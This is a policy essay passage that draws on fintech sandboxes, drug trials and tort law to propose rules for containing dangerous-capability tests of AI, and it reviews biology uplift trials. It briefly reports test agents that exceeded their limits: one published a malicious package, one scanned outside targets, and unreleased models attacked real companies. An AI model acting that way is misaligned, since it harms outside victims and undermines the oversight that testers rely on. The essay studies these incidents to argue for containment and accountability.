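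An initial check takes two to three weeks, and a panel of senior staff then takes another 8 to 12 weeks to consider the application, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. A successful firm then has about four weeks to prepare the test with a case officer. If it needs a licence, it applies separately for a restricted authorisation, which was the tool the FCA used most in the first year. The cap on customers has legal force because the FCA writes the limits from the test plan into the authorisation.

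Waivers are harder to get because the FCA can waive one of its own rules only if following it would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and only if the waiver would not damage the FCA's wider objectives. When the FCA proposed no-action letters in 2015, it wanted to keep the right to close a trial after issuing one.

The test plan sets out a timeline, measures of success, limits on duration and customers, a risk assessment, safeguards and an exit strategy. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* suggests three to six months for a test, and most now take about six. A test must have enough customers to give useful statistics, but no more than the risk allows.

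In 2015 the FCA considered several ways to protect customers in sandbox tests. One was to copy clinical trials, in which people give informed consent after learning about the risks and the available compensation. The FCA objected that inexperienced customers might not understand which rights they were giving up, and that cautious people would stay out, which would distort the results. Another option would have required the firm to compensate every loss, including investment losses, and to prove it had the money to do so. The FCA decided to agree safeguards case by case, with a minimum for ordinary consumers, who should not bear the risks of a test. They can always complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and can turn to the national compensation scheme if the firm fails. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims.

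The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes some of the extra safeguards. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. When software gave financial advice, a qualified adviser usually checked the advice before the customer acted on it. One company promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend 95% of its value, and it had to hold extra capital to cover those loans.

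The exit plan explains how the firm would wind down early, what it would tell customers and how it would handle their claims. After the test ends, the firm has three months to send the FCA a final report. If the test went well, the firm can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

Capability testers could copy most of this plan. The part about customers who already have the product is especially useful, because ending a run does not remove what an agent has left outside the sandbox, such as the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published. An exit plan for a capability test would assign people to look for such things, remove them and warn anyone affected.

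The cap on customers is harder to copy. A fintech firm knows who its customers are and can stop at 500, but an agent with an open internet connection has no customer list. Anthropic's research model, for example, scanned about 9,000 outside targets. A tester can cap this kind of exposure only by limiting which addresses the agent can reach.

### What happened to the firms

According to the FCA's report on the first year, the regulator received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. Three-quarters of the firms in the first round completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that finished received investment during or after the test.

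Nobody can tell from these figures how much the sandbox helped, because the FCA had no comparison group. It had also picked firms with new products, a clear plan and enough money to carry it out, and investors might well have backed such firms anyway. This is selection bias, which occurs when the firms that receive a treatment already differ from the rest.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this problem by comparing UK fintech firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA had judged both groups good enough to admit, which removes much of the difference in quality. The paper used quarterly data on the money that 56 firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019, a period in which the FCA admitted firms in five rounds. After entry, a firm raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more capital than firms still waiting, and its chance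 of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, from an average of 6%.

In a second comparison, the researchers matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered, by age, location, industry, stage of business and the chief executive's gender, and again found an increase of about 15%. They also found no sign that the firms that entered first had been raising more money beforehand.

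These are sensible methods, but some selection bias may remain. Matching cannot capture how good a firm's idea is. Comparing early and late entrants does not remove this bias if firms tend to apply just before they look for investors, because their funding would then have risen even without the sandbox.

The 15% figure is also not a true percentage. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. This makes the result depend on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The figure also fits poorly with their other main result, because a firm that is 50% more likely to raise money should raise about 50% more on average, unless its deals get smaller. The researchers report similar results from methods better suited to data with many zeros, so an increase seems likely, but its size is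 uncertain.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the *Review of Finance* version of the study, adds that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, were less convinced that the sandbox helps the firms in it. They matched each sandbox firm with a similar one outside, which gave them 46 pairs with company accounts and 38 with fundraising data. The sandbox firms did better than their matches, but they did no better after entering than before. This suggests that the FCA picks good firms more than it improves them. With only 38 pairs, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in funding.

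Hellmann and colleagues found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in the same industry and raised more money. They suggest that competitors can copy a solution once the FCA has accepted it. Something similar could happen in capability testing if evaluators published the test plans that a regulator had approved.

### What happened to the customers

A firm can do well on funding, survival and patents while its customers lose money, so these outcomes are poor evidence about whether a controlled exemption is safe. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability. The FCA's first-year report states that every test kept to the standard safeguards and that one firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product. It does not state how many customers complained or lost money.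 Nobody seems to have systematically counted customer losses, the closest equivalent in finance to infections among laboratory workers or injuries to trial volunteers.

The broadest survey is the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), which covers 73 sandboxes in 57 countries. About 70% of the regulators who responded had consumer safeguards, and half had changed a regulation because of a live test. These percentages probably come from the CGAP-World Bank *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), which went to 62 regulators and received 31 responses, so they describe only the regulators who chose to answer.

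The World Bank also states that no country had recorded a consumer complaint against a sandbox firm. Dozens of schemes involved real customers, so it is more likely that regulators did not record which complaints came from sandbox tests than that nobody complained. The World Bank advises regulators to watch for complaints and suggests surveying customers after a test.

Some individual tests did measure outcomes for customers, but they were designed to find benefits. In one UK test, people who used a savings app saved significantly more than a control group. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed Upstart's lending model, which used information such as applicants' education and job history. The model approved 27% more borrowers than a traditional one, at interest rates 16% lower. Lenders have a strong incentive to measure approvals, but it takes longer to learn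 how many of the extra borrowers later regretted the loan.

Fahy (2022), in *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice*, notes that researchers have concentrated on how to design sandboxes and have done little work on how they perform. A study of harm would not be difficult to design. The FCA and the ombudsman could compare complaints per thousand customers at firms that had been through the sandbox and at similar firms that had not. Until somebody does this, developers have very little evidence from fintech sandboxes that supervised testing is safe.

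### Riskwashing

In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Hilary Allen (2019) warned that countries were adopting sandboxes with almost no critical analysis. She is sceptical that regulators should promote financial innovation at all, especially at the expense of consumers or financial stability. She thinks the best argument for a sandbox is that regulators can use it to try out new ways of supervising innovations that will arrive anyway. Doing that well takes a lot of staff, and without them a sandbox is just deregulation. She recommends that any US law creating a sandbox expire automatically, so that Congress has to look at the results before renewing it.

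Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, go further and accuse the FCA's sandbox of "riskwashing". By analogy with greenwashing, this means that a regulator makes a product seem less risky by assessing it superficially or narrowly. They give three reasons. First, the sandbox gives products a stamp of approval although it cannot control risks to the whole financial system. Second, outsiders cannot see how it works, and the FCA's sandbox team declined to answer the researchers' detailed questions. Third, the FCA helps a firm work out its product's risks and then judges the same product, so its judgment is not independent.

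The sandbox's defenders can point out that the FCA turns most applicants away. It had accepted 27% of applications by the end of 2023 and 13% in 2025, according to its reports *10 Year Anniversary* and *Innovation Insights* respectively. It tells applicants that it will not endorse their business. Accepted firms must also still meet the licensing conditions. Several firms in the first two rounds wanted to underwrite insurance but could not meet the requirements for insurers, so they had to partner with an established insurer. The defenders also argue that a new product will reach the public eventually, and that it is better for a regulator to see it first with a few hundred customers than with a million.

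This is a good answer to the charge of deregulation, at least for a regulator with the FCA's resources. It is a less convincing answer to the concern that the sandbox gives firms a stamp of approval. Cornelli and colleagues found that funding rose in the first quarter after a firm entered the sandbox, and they interpret acceptance as a certificate that reassures investors. A six-month test would still have been running then, with no results. Investors were therefore responding to the FCA's choice of firm and treating entry as an endorsement, whatever the FCA told applicants.

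The same could happen with AI models. A developer can announce that a government institute has tested its model, and customers may take this as a sign that the model is safe, although a test that finds no dangerous ability is weak evidence of safety. The institute also depends on the developer for access and often works with it on the test. One remedy would be to publish what the institute tested, under what conditions and with how much computing power, whenever a developer mentions the test in public.

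### AI regulatory sandboxes

Legislators have borrowed the fintech model for AI products. Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, each member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test systems under supervision before selling them. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines, but it remains liable for damage to third parties. Article 58 leaves the detailed rules to the European Commission. Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data inside a sandbox, for purposes such as public health. Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. Such tests need an approved plan and normally the participants' consent, and can last up to six months, extendable once by another six.

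Member states had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, but the Digital Omnibus amendment moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies have less reason to want a sandbox before those dates.

In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal regulations, renewable up to a total of ten years. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Utah and Texas already run their own schemes. In October 2025, the UK government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test AI products under relaxed rules in several industries. The government would need legislation to relax rules that Parliament has set.

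All of these schemes relax duties on products that a company hopes to sell, and none was designed for hazardous tests. Someone who switches off a model's safeguards to see whether it can break into a network has no product to launch. Apart from tests in real-world conditions, the AI Act does not apply to most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so a developer needs no relief from it to run a sealed hacking test. However, criminal law is an obstacle to some other dangerous tests.

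### Protecting the authorised tester

In the UK it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including with AI. A tester who asks a model for such an image to test its safeguards, and gets one, may have committed the offence. Developers and child-protection groups therefore could not check directly whether a model could produce this material, and often found out only after offenders had used it to do so.

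In November 2025 the UK government proposed an exemption as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in April 2026. The Act lets ministers authorise bodies such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, to test whether models can generate such images. The power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said that a group of experts would help design the conditions for testing, which are meant to keep the material secure and protect the testers' welfare. The Act alone does not protect testers, because ministers must first set out the scheme in regulations.

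This permission is much closer to a select-agent certificate than to the FCA's sandbox, because the state lifts a real prohibition for named bodies and a particular purpose, on condition of containment. The regulations will matter more than the principle. They should set out how long an authorisation lasts, who can withdraw it and what a tester must report, as the select-agent rules do.

Researchers in the United States asked for a different exemption and did not get it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, a group of security companies and researchers asked for another to cover research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI.

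The Copyright Office agreed that such research was valuable but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed its advice. The Office was not persuaded that Section 1201 was blocking the researchers. Their main problems were terms of service, suspended accounts and limits on how many requests they could send, and an exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account. The decision was probably right on the law, but the researchers still had the same problems.

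*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) addresses those problems by asking developers to make two promises to independent researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue anyone who tests the developer's models in good faith and follows its rules for disclosing flaws, and the second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend such a researcher's account. Because developers worry that malicious users would pose as researchers, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or that researchers could appeal to an independent reviewer after a suspension.

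The proposal would help people who test released models without an invitation, and it would require little from developers. It would do less for a contractor or government institute that already has an agreement with the developer. Because it is a private promise, it can waive only the developer's own claims. It cannot prevent a prosecution or waive the claims of another company that an agent attacks.

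Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent victims from suing. Both the policy and the existing copyright exemption define good faith partly by whether the researcher carries out the work in a way designed to avoid harm. Capability testing could use the same condition, with legal protection only for testers who have a sealed environment, a written scope and a live monitor. Testers would then have a reason to set up these safeguards that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

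A statute that protected testers would need to be narrow, because otherwise a company could describe almost any reckless experiment as safety research. It should name the kind of test, the approved bodies and the environment, and it should not protect anything that staff knowingly allow an agent to do outside that environment.

### Who pays when a test harms an outsider

Criminal law fits these accidents poorly. The US hacking statute generally requires intentional access to a computer, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to have known the access was unauthorised. An AI model cannot be prosecuted, and staff who believed their sandbox was sealed did not intend to break into anything. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against someone who knew agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue.

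A victim could instead sue for negligence, and would have to show that the tester failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Carelessness should now be easier to prove. Before July 2026, a tester could argue that nobody expected a model to attack a stranger during a test, but that argument became very weak after four organisations disclosed such cases within about two weeks. In California, a law in force since January 2026 also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

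A bigger obstacle may be that courts in England and the United States are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. A company that spends a month replacing passwords and checking its servers has lost money, but there may have been no injury or physical damage.

The victim also has to work out whom to sue. A single test can involve a developer that supplied the model, a contractor that built the environment and an evaluator that started the run. Their contracts may divide the cost among them, but the victim has not signed those contracts and usually cannot see them. Anthropic and Irregular left it unclear who was at fault in their own case, and a victim should not have to settle that question before getting any money.

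Drug trials offer a better arrangement. In France, where the Rennes trial took place, the sponsor must carry insurance and compensate an injured participant unless it proves it was not at fault. It can then dispute with its contractors who should bear the cost. In a capability test, the developer is the natural equivalent of the sponsor. It usually has the most money, benefits from the results, and decides who gets the model without safeguards. Making the developer liable in the same way would also keep small evaluators in business, since a single successful claim might ruin them.

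Liability is worth little if the company responsible cannot pay. TeGenero, the small German firm behind the 2006 London trial, reportedly had insurance of £2 million for six badly injured men, and it became insolvent within months. The FCA can require a firm to prove that it can cover every loss, which would have dealt with this problem. A large AI developer could probably meet most claims from its own funds, but a start-up that tests a powerful open-weight model might not be able to, and should have to show that it is insured before it begins.

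Whether a victim can sue a government evaluator depends on the country. People can sue the UK government for the negligence of its staff much as they would sue a private employer, so a victim of an AISI test could bring a claim. In the United States, the federal government keeps its immunity for decisions that involve policy judgment, and it might argue that the design of a national-security test is one of them. If a court agreed, a victim of a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have no claim against the body that ran it. Congress could fix this by creating a compensation fund, as it did in 1986 for people injured by vaccines.

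Developers may object, with some reason, that automatic compensation would discourage testing, and that an untested model is more dangerous than a tested one. But the known incidents were rare and seem to have done limited damage, so insurance should be affordable for a tester with good containment. If an insurer refused to cover a test at any reasonable price, the developer would learn before the first run that its sandbox may not be secure enough.

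## Randomised trials of AI help with laboratory work

Researchers could only estimate how much the FCA's sandbox helped fintech firms, because the FCA had chosen which firms to admit. Clinical trials avoid this problem by assigning the treatment at random, and some capability testers now do the same. In their human uplift studies, the treatment is access to an AI model, and the outcome is how well people do a task related to something dangerous. Much of this work is in biology, because developers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a virus.

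### How an uplift trial works

These trials usually compare a group using an AI model and the internet with a group using the internet alone. The internet-only group is the baseline because anyone who wants to misuse biology already has search engines, textbooks and videos. Random assignment should spread talented people fairly evenly between the groups, so if the AI group does much better, the model is the most likely reason.

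Researchers also preregister their trials, recording in advance what will count as success and how they will analyse the results. Otherwise they could measure a dozen outcomes and report whichever one suited them.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) for a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person is only passing on its answers. They measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it, the uplift is 2. If nobody succeeds without AI, the uplift is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, however, it may be due to chance. If 3% of people could succeed unaided, a group of 30 would still have a 40% chance of containing none of them.

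### The Active Site trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that resemble stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a sample of RNA. Nobody gave them instructions for the experiments or told them which materials to use.

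The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The P value in the table is the chance of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI made no difference.

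| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

AI therefore had no significant effect on completing the core tasks, but there were signs that it helped with individual steps. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. The result for regular attenders is significant by the usual test, but it excludes people who dropped out, so chance alone no longer decided who was in each group.

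In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI made success less likely. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the planned threshold for success in producing the virus, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

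### What the result rules out

The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants completed them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. The 95% range for the uplift ratio on the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of a ratio large enough to worry about, and the trial makes that very unlikely for these models and users. They recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers first state the largest effect they would tolerate and then show that the true effect is smaller. Any developer that cites a trial as evidence of safety should meet this standard.

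The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Although this is only a forecast, it gives developers a starting point for deciding in advance which result would require stronger safeguards.

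### Evidence on newer models

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found when they reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The review suggests that lack of practical skill explains fewer of the failures than it first appeared. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces of DNA, of whom only 12 (21%) assembled them correctly. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical step may have been as high as 41%.

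The models had often given wrong advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. A new trial could well find more uplift, but the reanalysis alone cannot show that it would, because better advice helps only if a novice acts on it correctly.

Amazon has tested whether an unreleased model helps people plan attacks, without any laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model's help and others with only internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which people had used the model. The researchers balanced the groups by experience with AI, which makes this a controlled comparison but not clearly a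 randomised trial.

Under criteria set beforehand, uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then strengthened the model's safeguards, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

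This demanding test may make it too easy to miss a harm. Gupta and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons rises. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to report the uncorrected results too. Monitoring committees in drug trials accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and uplift studies should do the same, because missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm.

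Experts appeared to get more help from AI in Anthropic's 2026 tests. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on written planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully viable. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models yet, so how much they help novices with laboratory work is unknown.

### Keeping the trial safe

Active Site's trial tested dangerous capabilities with safeguards off, and it relied mainly on non-dangerous materials for safety. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacteria and the virus were types that do not cause disease. The tasks were also unconnected, so nobody carried out the whole process. This approach is close to the biological containment that scientists agreed on at Asilomar. The work took place at biosafety level 2, after safety training, and an institutional biosafety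 committee was involved.

Participants could use the unfiltered models only on study devices during study hours, and the researchers kept records of their conversations. The published eligibility rules cover age, availability, English and lack of experience, but do not mention a background check. That seems like a gap, since the trial gave 153 people weeks of practice in skills that the researchers say could be used for harm.

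An institutional review board approved the protocol, as it would for a drug trial. But under US federal rules, such boards should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board can approve an uplift trial without asking whether its results would help an attacker. A hacking test with no human participants would not normally go to a board, even though it may put outsiders at greater risk.

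Active Site filled part of this gap with an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of its ten members represented funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The funders had no authority over the design, but it would be better if they had no vote on publication either. The Forum has also funded a set of about 1,000 test questions on bacterial threats. According to *Latest from the FMF*, it put off releasing them until reviewers had checked whether publishing them would be hazardous.

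### How well a stand-in predicts the real task

Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, because waiting to see who has a heart attack would take years. A surrogate is useful only if improving it also improves what patients care about. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs had steadied patients' heartbeats, but patients taking them died at a higher rate than those taking a placebo.

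Doctors discovered that mistake by following patients until the real outcome occurred, but biosecurity researchers cannot check a stand-in task this way because they never run the real task.

The Active Site tasks could make misuse look easier or harder than it is. They were easier than real misuse because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and worked on a simplified version of DNA assembly. But they were harder in other ways, because participants had to stop after eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the low completion rate for the core tasks is less reassuring than it looks.

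Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether results on one safe stand-in task predict results on others like it. Researchers would measure how similar the tasks are, and would trust a stand-in only if its results explained more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. That is a modest requirement, and predicting results on a dangerous task from results on a safe one would still be guesswork.

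Researchers can test whether written exams predict laboratory work, and so far the exams have predicted it poorly. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices with AI have also been about four times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based biology tests. Anyone relying on those scores would have expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found it did.

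Trials of novices may also go out of date. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where agents plan molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments that carry them out. People still built it, stocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. But the more such laboratories can do, the less a trial of novices' practical skills will reveal about the risk. Active Site is considering studies of experts and of AI-directed laboratories, according to the research training programme MATS.

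### A checklist for reporting tests

Medical journals found that reports of trials often left out details readers needed to judge them. CONSORT, a checklist introduced in 1996, lists what these reports should include, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and how many patients dropped out. Hong and colleagues followed the 2025 version.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard, based partly on CONSORT, for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how they elicited its abilities and how well people do on the same test. They should also say what result would have changed their conclusion and how long they had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer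 shows it to an independent body such as AISI, which provides a statement for the report.

The standard covers written benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. Its criteria apply to how a test is reported, not to the quality of the test, so a developer could meet them by fully describing a poor test. Even so, Gupta and colleagues write that no single model report had satisfied the criteria.

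STREAM's summary checklist has no item on containment or incidents, whereas CONSORT has one on harms to participants. It would be easy to add an item for developers to state how they checked the test environment, how they monitored the runs and whether any agent went out of scope. Developers who published a capability score would then also have to report whether the model had attacked anyone during the test.

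### Trials that outlast the models

The trial lasted eight weeks, which is short for a drug trial but long in AI development. Four leading models came out while it was running, according to a METR post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. The AI group got access to some of them, including GPT-5, partway through, whereas a drug trial would normally keep the treatment the same throughout.

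The results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. That is quick by the standards of medical AI, where the median randomised trial tests a model released 21 months earlier, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). For preprints of all kinds, the median is three months. A developer typically has a few days to a few weeks to test a finished model before planning its release, so it cannot wait for a trial of this kind.

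Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, outside the release cycle, and using benchmarks to test each model in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which developers could easily afford. Skilled staff are harder to find, since setting up the trial took four people more than a year. Righetti also suggests that when decisions need constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants using new models as they come out. Platform trials in medicine work similarly, adding and dropping treatments under a single protocol. In 2020 the UK's RECOVERY trial used this design to show within about three months that a cheap steroid reduced deaths among severely ill Covid patients. A continuous uplift trial would need to keep recruiting people for the internet-only group too, because novices' general skills and the internet change.

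Benchmarks can fill the gaps between trials only if they predict uplift. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in Stephen Turner's newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, suggests using a trial's records to find where a model helped or misled people, then building cheap tests of those points that researchers can rerun on every new model. SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis is a step towards this. But each new benchmark would still be a surrogate, and researchers would need several trials with different results before they could tell whether it predicted uplift.

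Twice-yearly trials also rely on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds dangerous capabilities. Developers can do this for models that run on their own servers, though people may misuse a model in the meantime. A trial of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 would have to finish before release, because the developer cannot tighten its safeguards afterwards.

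## Arguments for and against the comparison

Nobody has randomly assigned AI developers to different rules to see which rules keep tests contained. The case for borrowing rules from drug trials or pathogen laboratories therefore rests on comparison, and scholars disagree about how much a comparison can prove.

### What an analogy can support

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists several ways researchers use analogies, such as to explain a new technology, anticipate its effects and design institutions to govern it. It adds that a difference between two fields can sometimes make the comparison more useful. For example, testers cannot directly copy the weakened bacteria of Asilomar, but they can look for another safeguard that works automatically, such as computing access that expires.

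An analogy can show that people can work under a rule and how the rule tends to fail. The rule can be expected to have the same effect in a new field only if whatever makes it work is also present there. A drug company's seven-day report is useful because the FDA can stop the trial in response. An AI developer could meet the same deadline and achieve little if the office receiving the report had no power to act. Such conditions matter much more than whether a model resembles a drug. The rule also has to work in its original field, and the evidence for that is thin for biosafety levels and thinner for fintech sandboxes.

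### The case for borrowing

The most detailed case comes from *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Drawing on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, the report examines what the FDA's methods could offer regulators of foundation models, which are AI models that can do a wide range of tasks. It concludes that these models are more novel than the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and at least as complex, and that their risks may be just as severe.

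The institute attributes the FDA's record to five features that work together. The agency checks riskier and newer products more thoroughly, deals with developers from an early stage and has wide powers to demand information. Developers must prove that their products are safe and effective. The FDA also approves enough useful products to keep its authority.

Of the institute's arguments, the one that matters most for capability tests is that a regulator should step in once a risk is identifiable but before it can spread out of control. In 2023 the institute put the main checkpoint for AI just before release, which it saw as the most obvious point at which risks could spread. In 2026, unreleased models attacked real companies, so by the institute's reasoning there should be another checkpoint before a dangerous test. Drug law already has two checkpoints, one before the first volunteer takes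 the drug and one before the company can sell it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made a similar point after the Hugging Face break-in. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). If he is right, developers should secure a dangerous test at least as strictly as a released product.

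The institute also wants governments to act before a disaster, which the United States did not do with drugs. In 1937 a medicine made with an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and Congress then required companies to submit new drugs for review before selling them.

### The case against

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what they call approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI does not yet meet.

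Clinical trials depend on a well-defined product. A drug molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so regulators can combine data from thousands of patients. But people can retrain an AI model or build new software around it, and regulators have no clear rule for when the result counts as a new product.

Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. They can look for liver damage, for example, and measure how often it happens. AI regulators may be able to name a harm without being able to estimate its probability, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

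A drug that fails in development usually goes unused, whereas somebody might steal or copy an unreleased AI model, and the harm could spread across borders. Responsibility for AI is also divided. The company that deploys a model may change its risks but lack the information needed to test it properly.

Their evidence on enforcement comes from the FDA. Companies whose drugs it approved in 2008 had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

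Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this makes approval regulation for AI impossible, because the conditions could change. When Congress first regulated drugs, in 1906, it gave the government no power to block a drug before it went on sale. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, thinks that FDA-style rules suit particular applications better than the underlying models, and that financial regulation, which considers risks across a whole system, may be a better guide for the models.

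### Approving a product and supervising a test

Some of these objections are weaker for supervising a test, because that is a narrower job than approving a product. A test involves one version of a model, in one environment, with a known set of tools. The supervisor does not have to decide whether a retrained model is a new product, because testing it counts as a new test in either case. Separating testing from training is harder, and OpenAI's agents first got online during training. A rule could avoid this problem by covering any work in which a highly capable model uses tools without its usual safeguards, whatever the developer calls it.

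The supervisor of a test also has less to predict than someone approving a model, who must judge what millions of people might do with it. The supervisor mainly has to check that the agent stays within bounds. Much about the sandbox is still uncertain, because nobody can list all its flaws in advance, and testers must choose the containment before they know how dangerous the model is.

Dangerous-capability testing also involves fewer organisations, usually a developer, an evaluator and perhaps a contractor. The law could make one of them responsible for the whole test, as it does with the sponsor of a drug trial.

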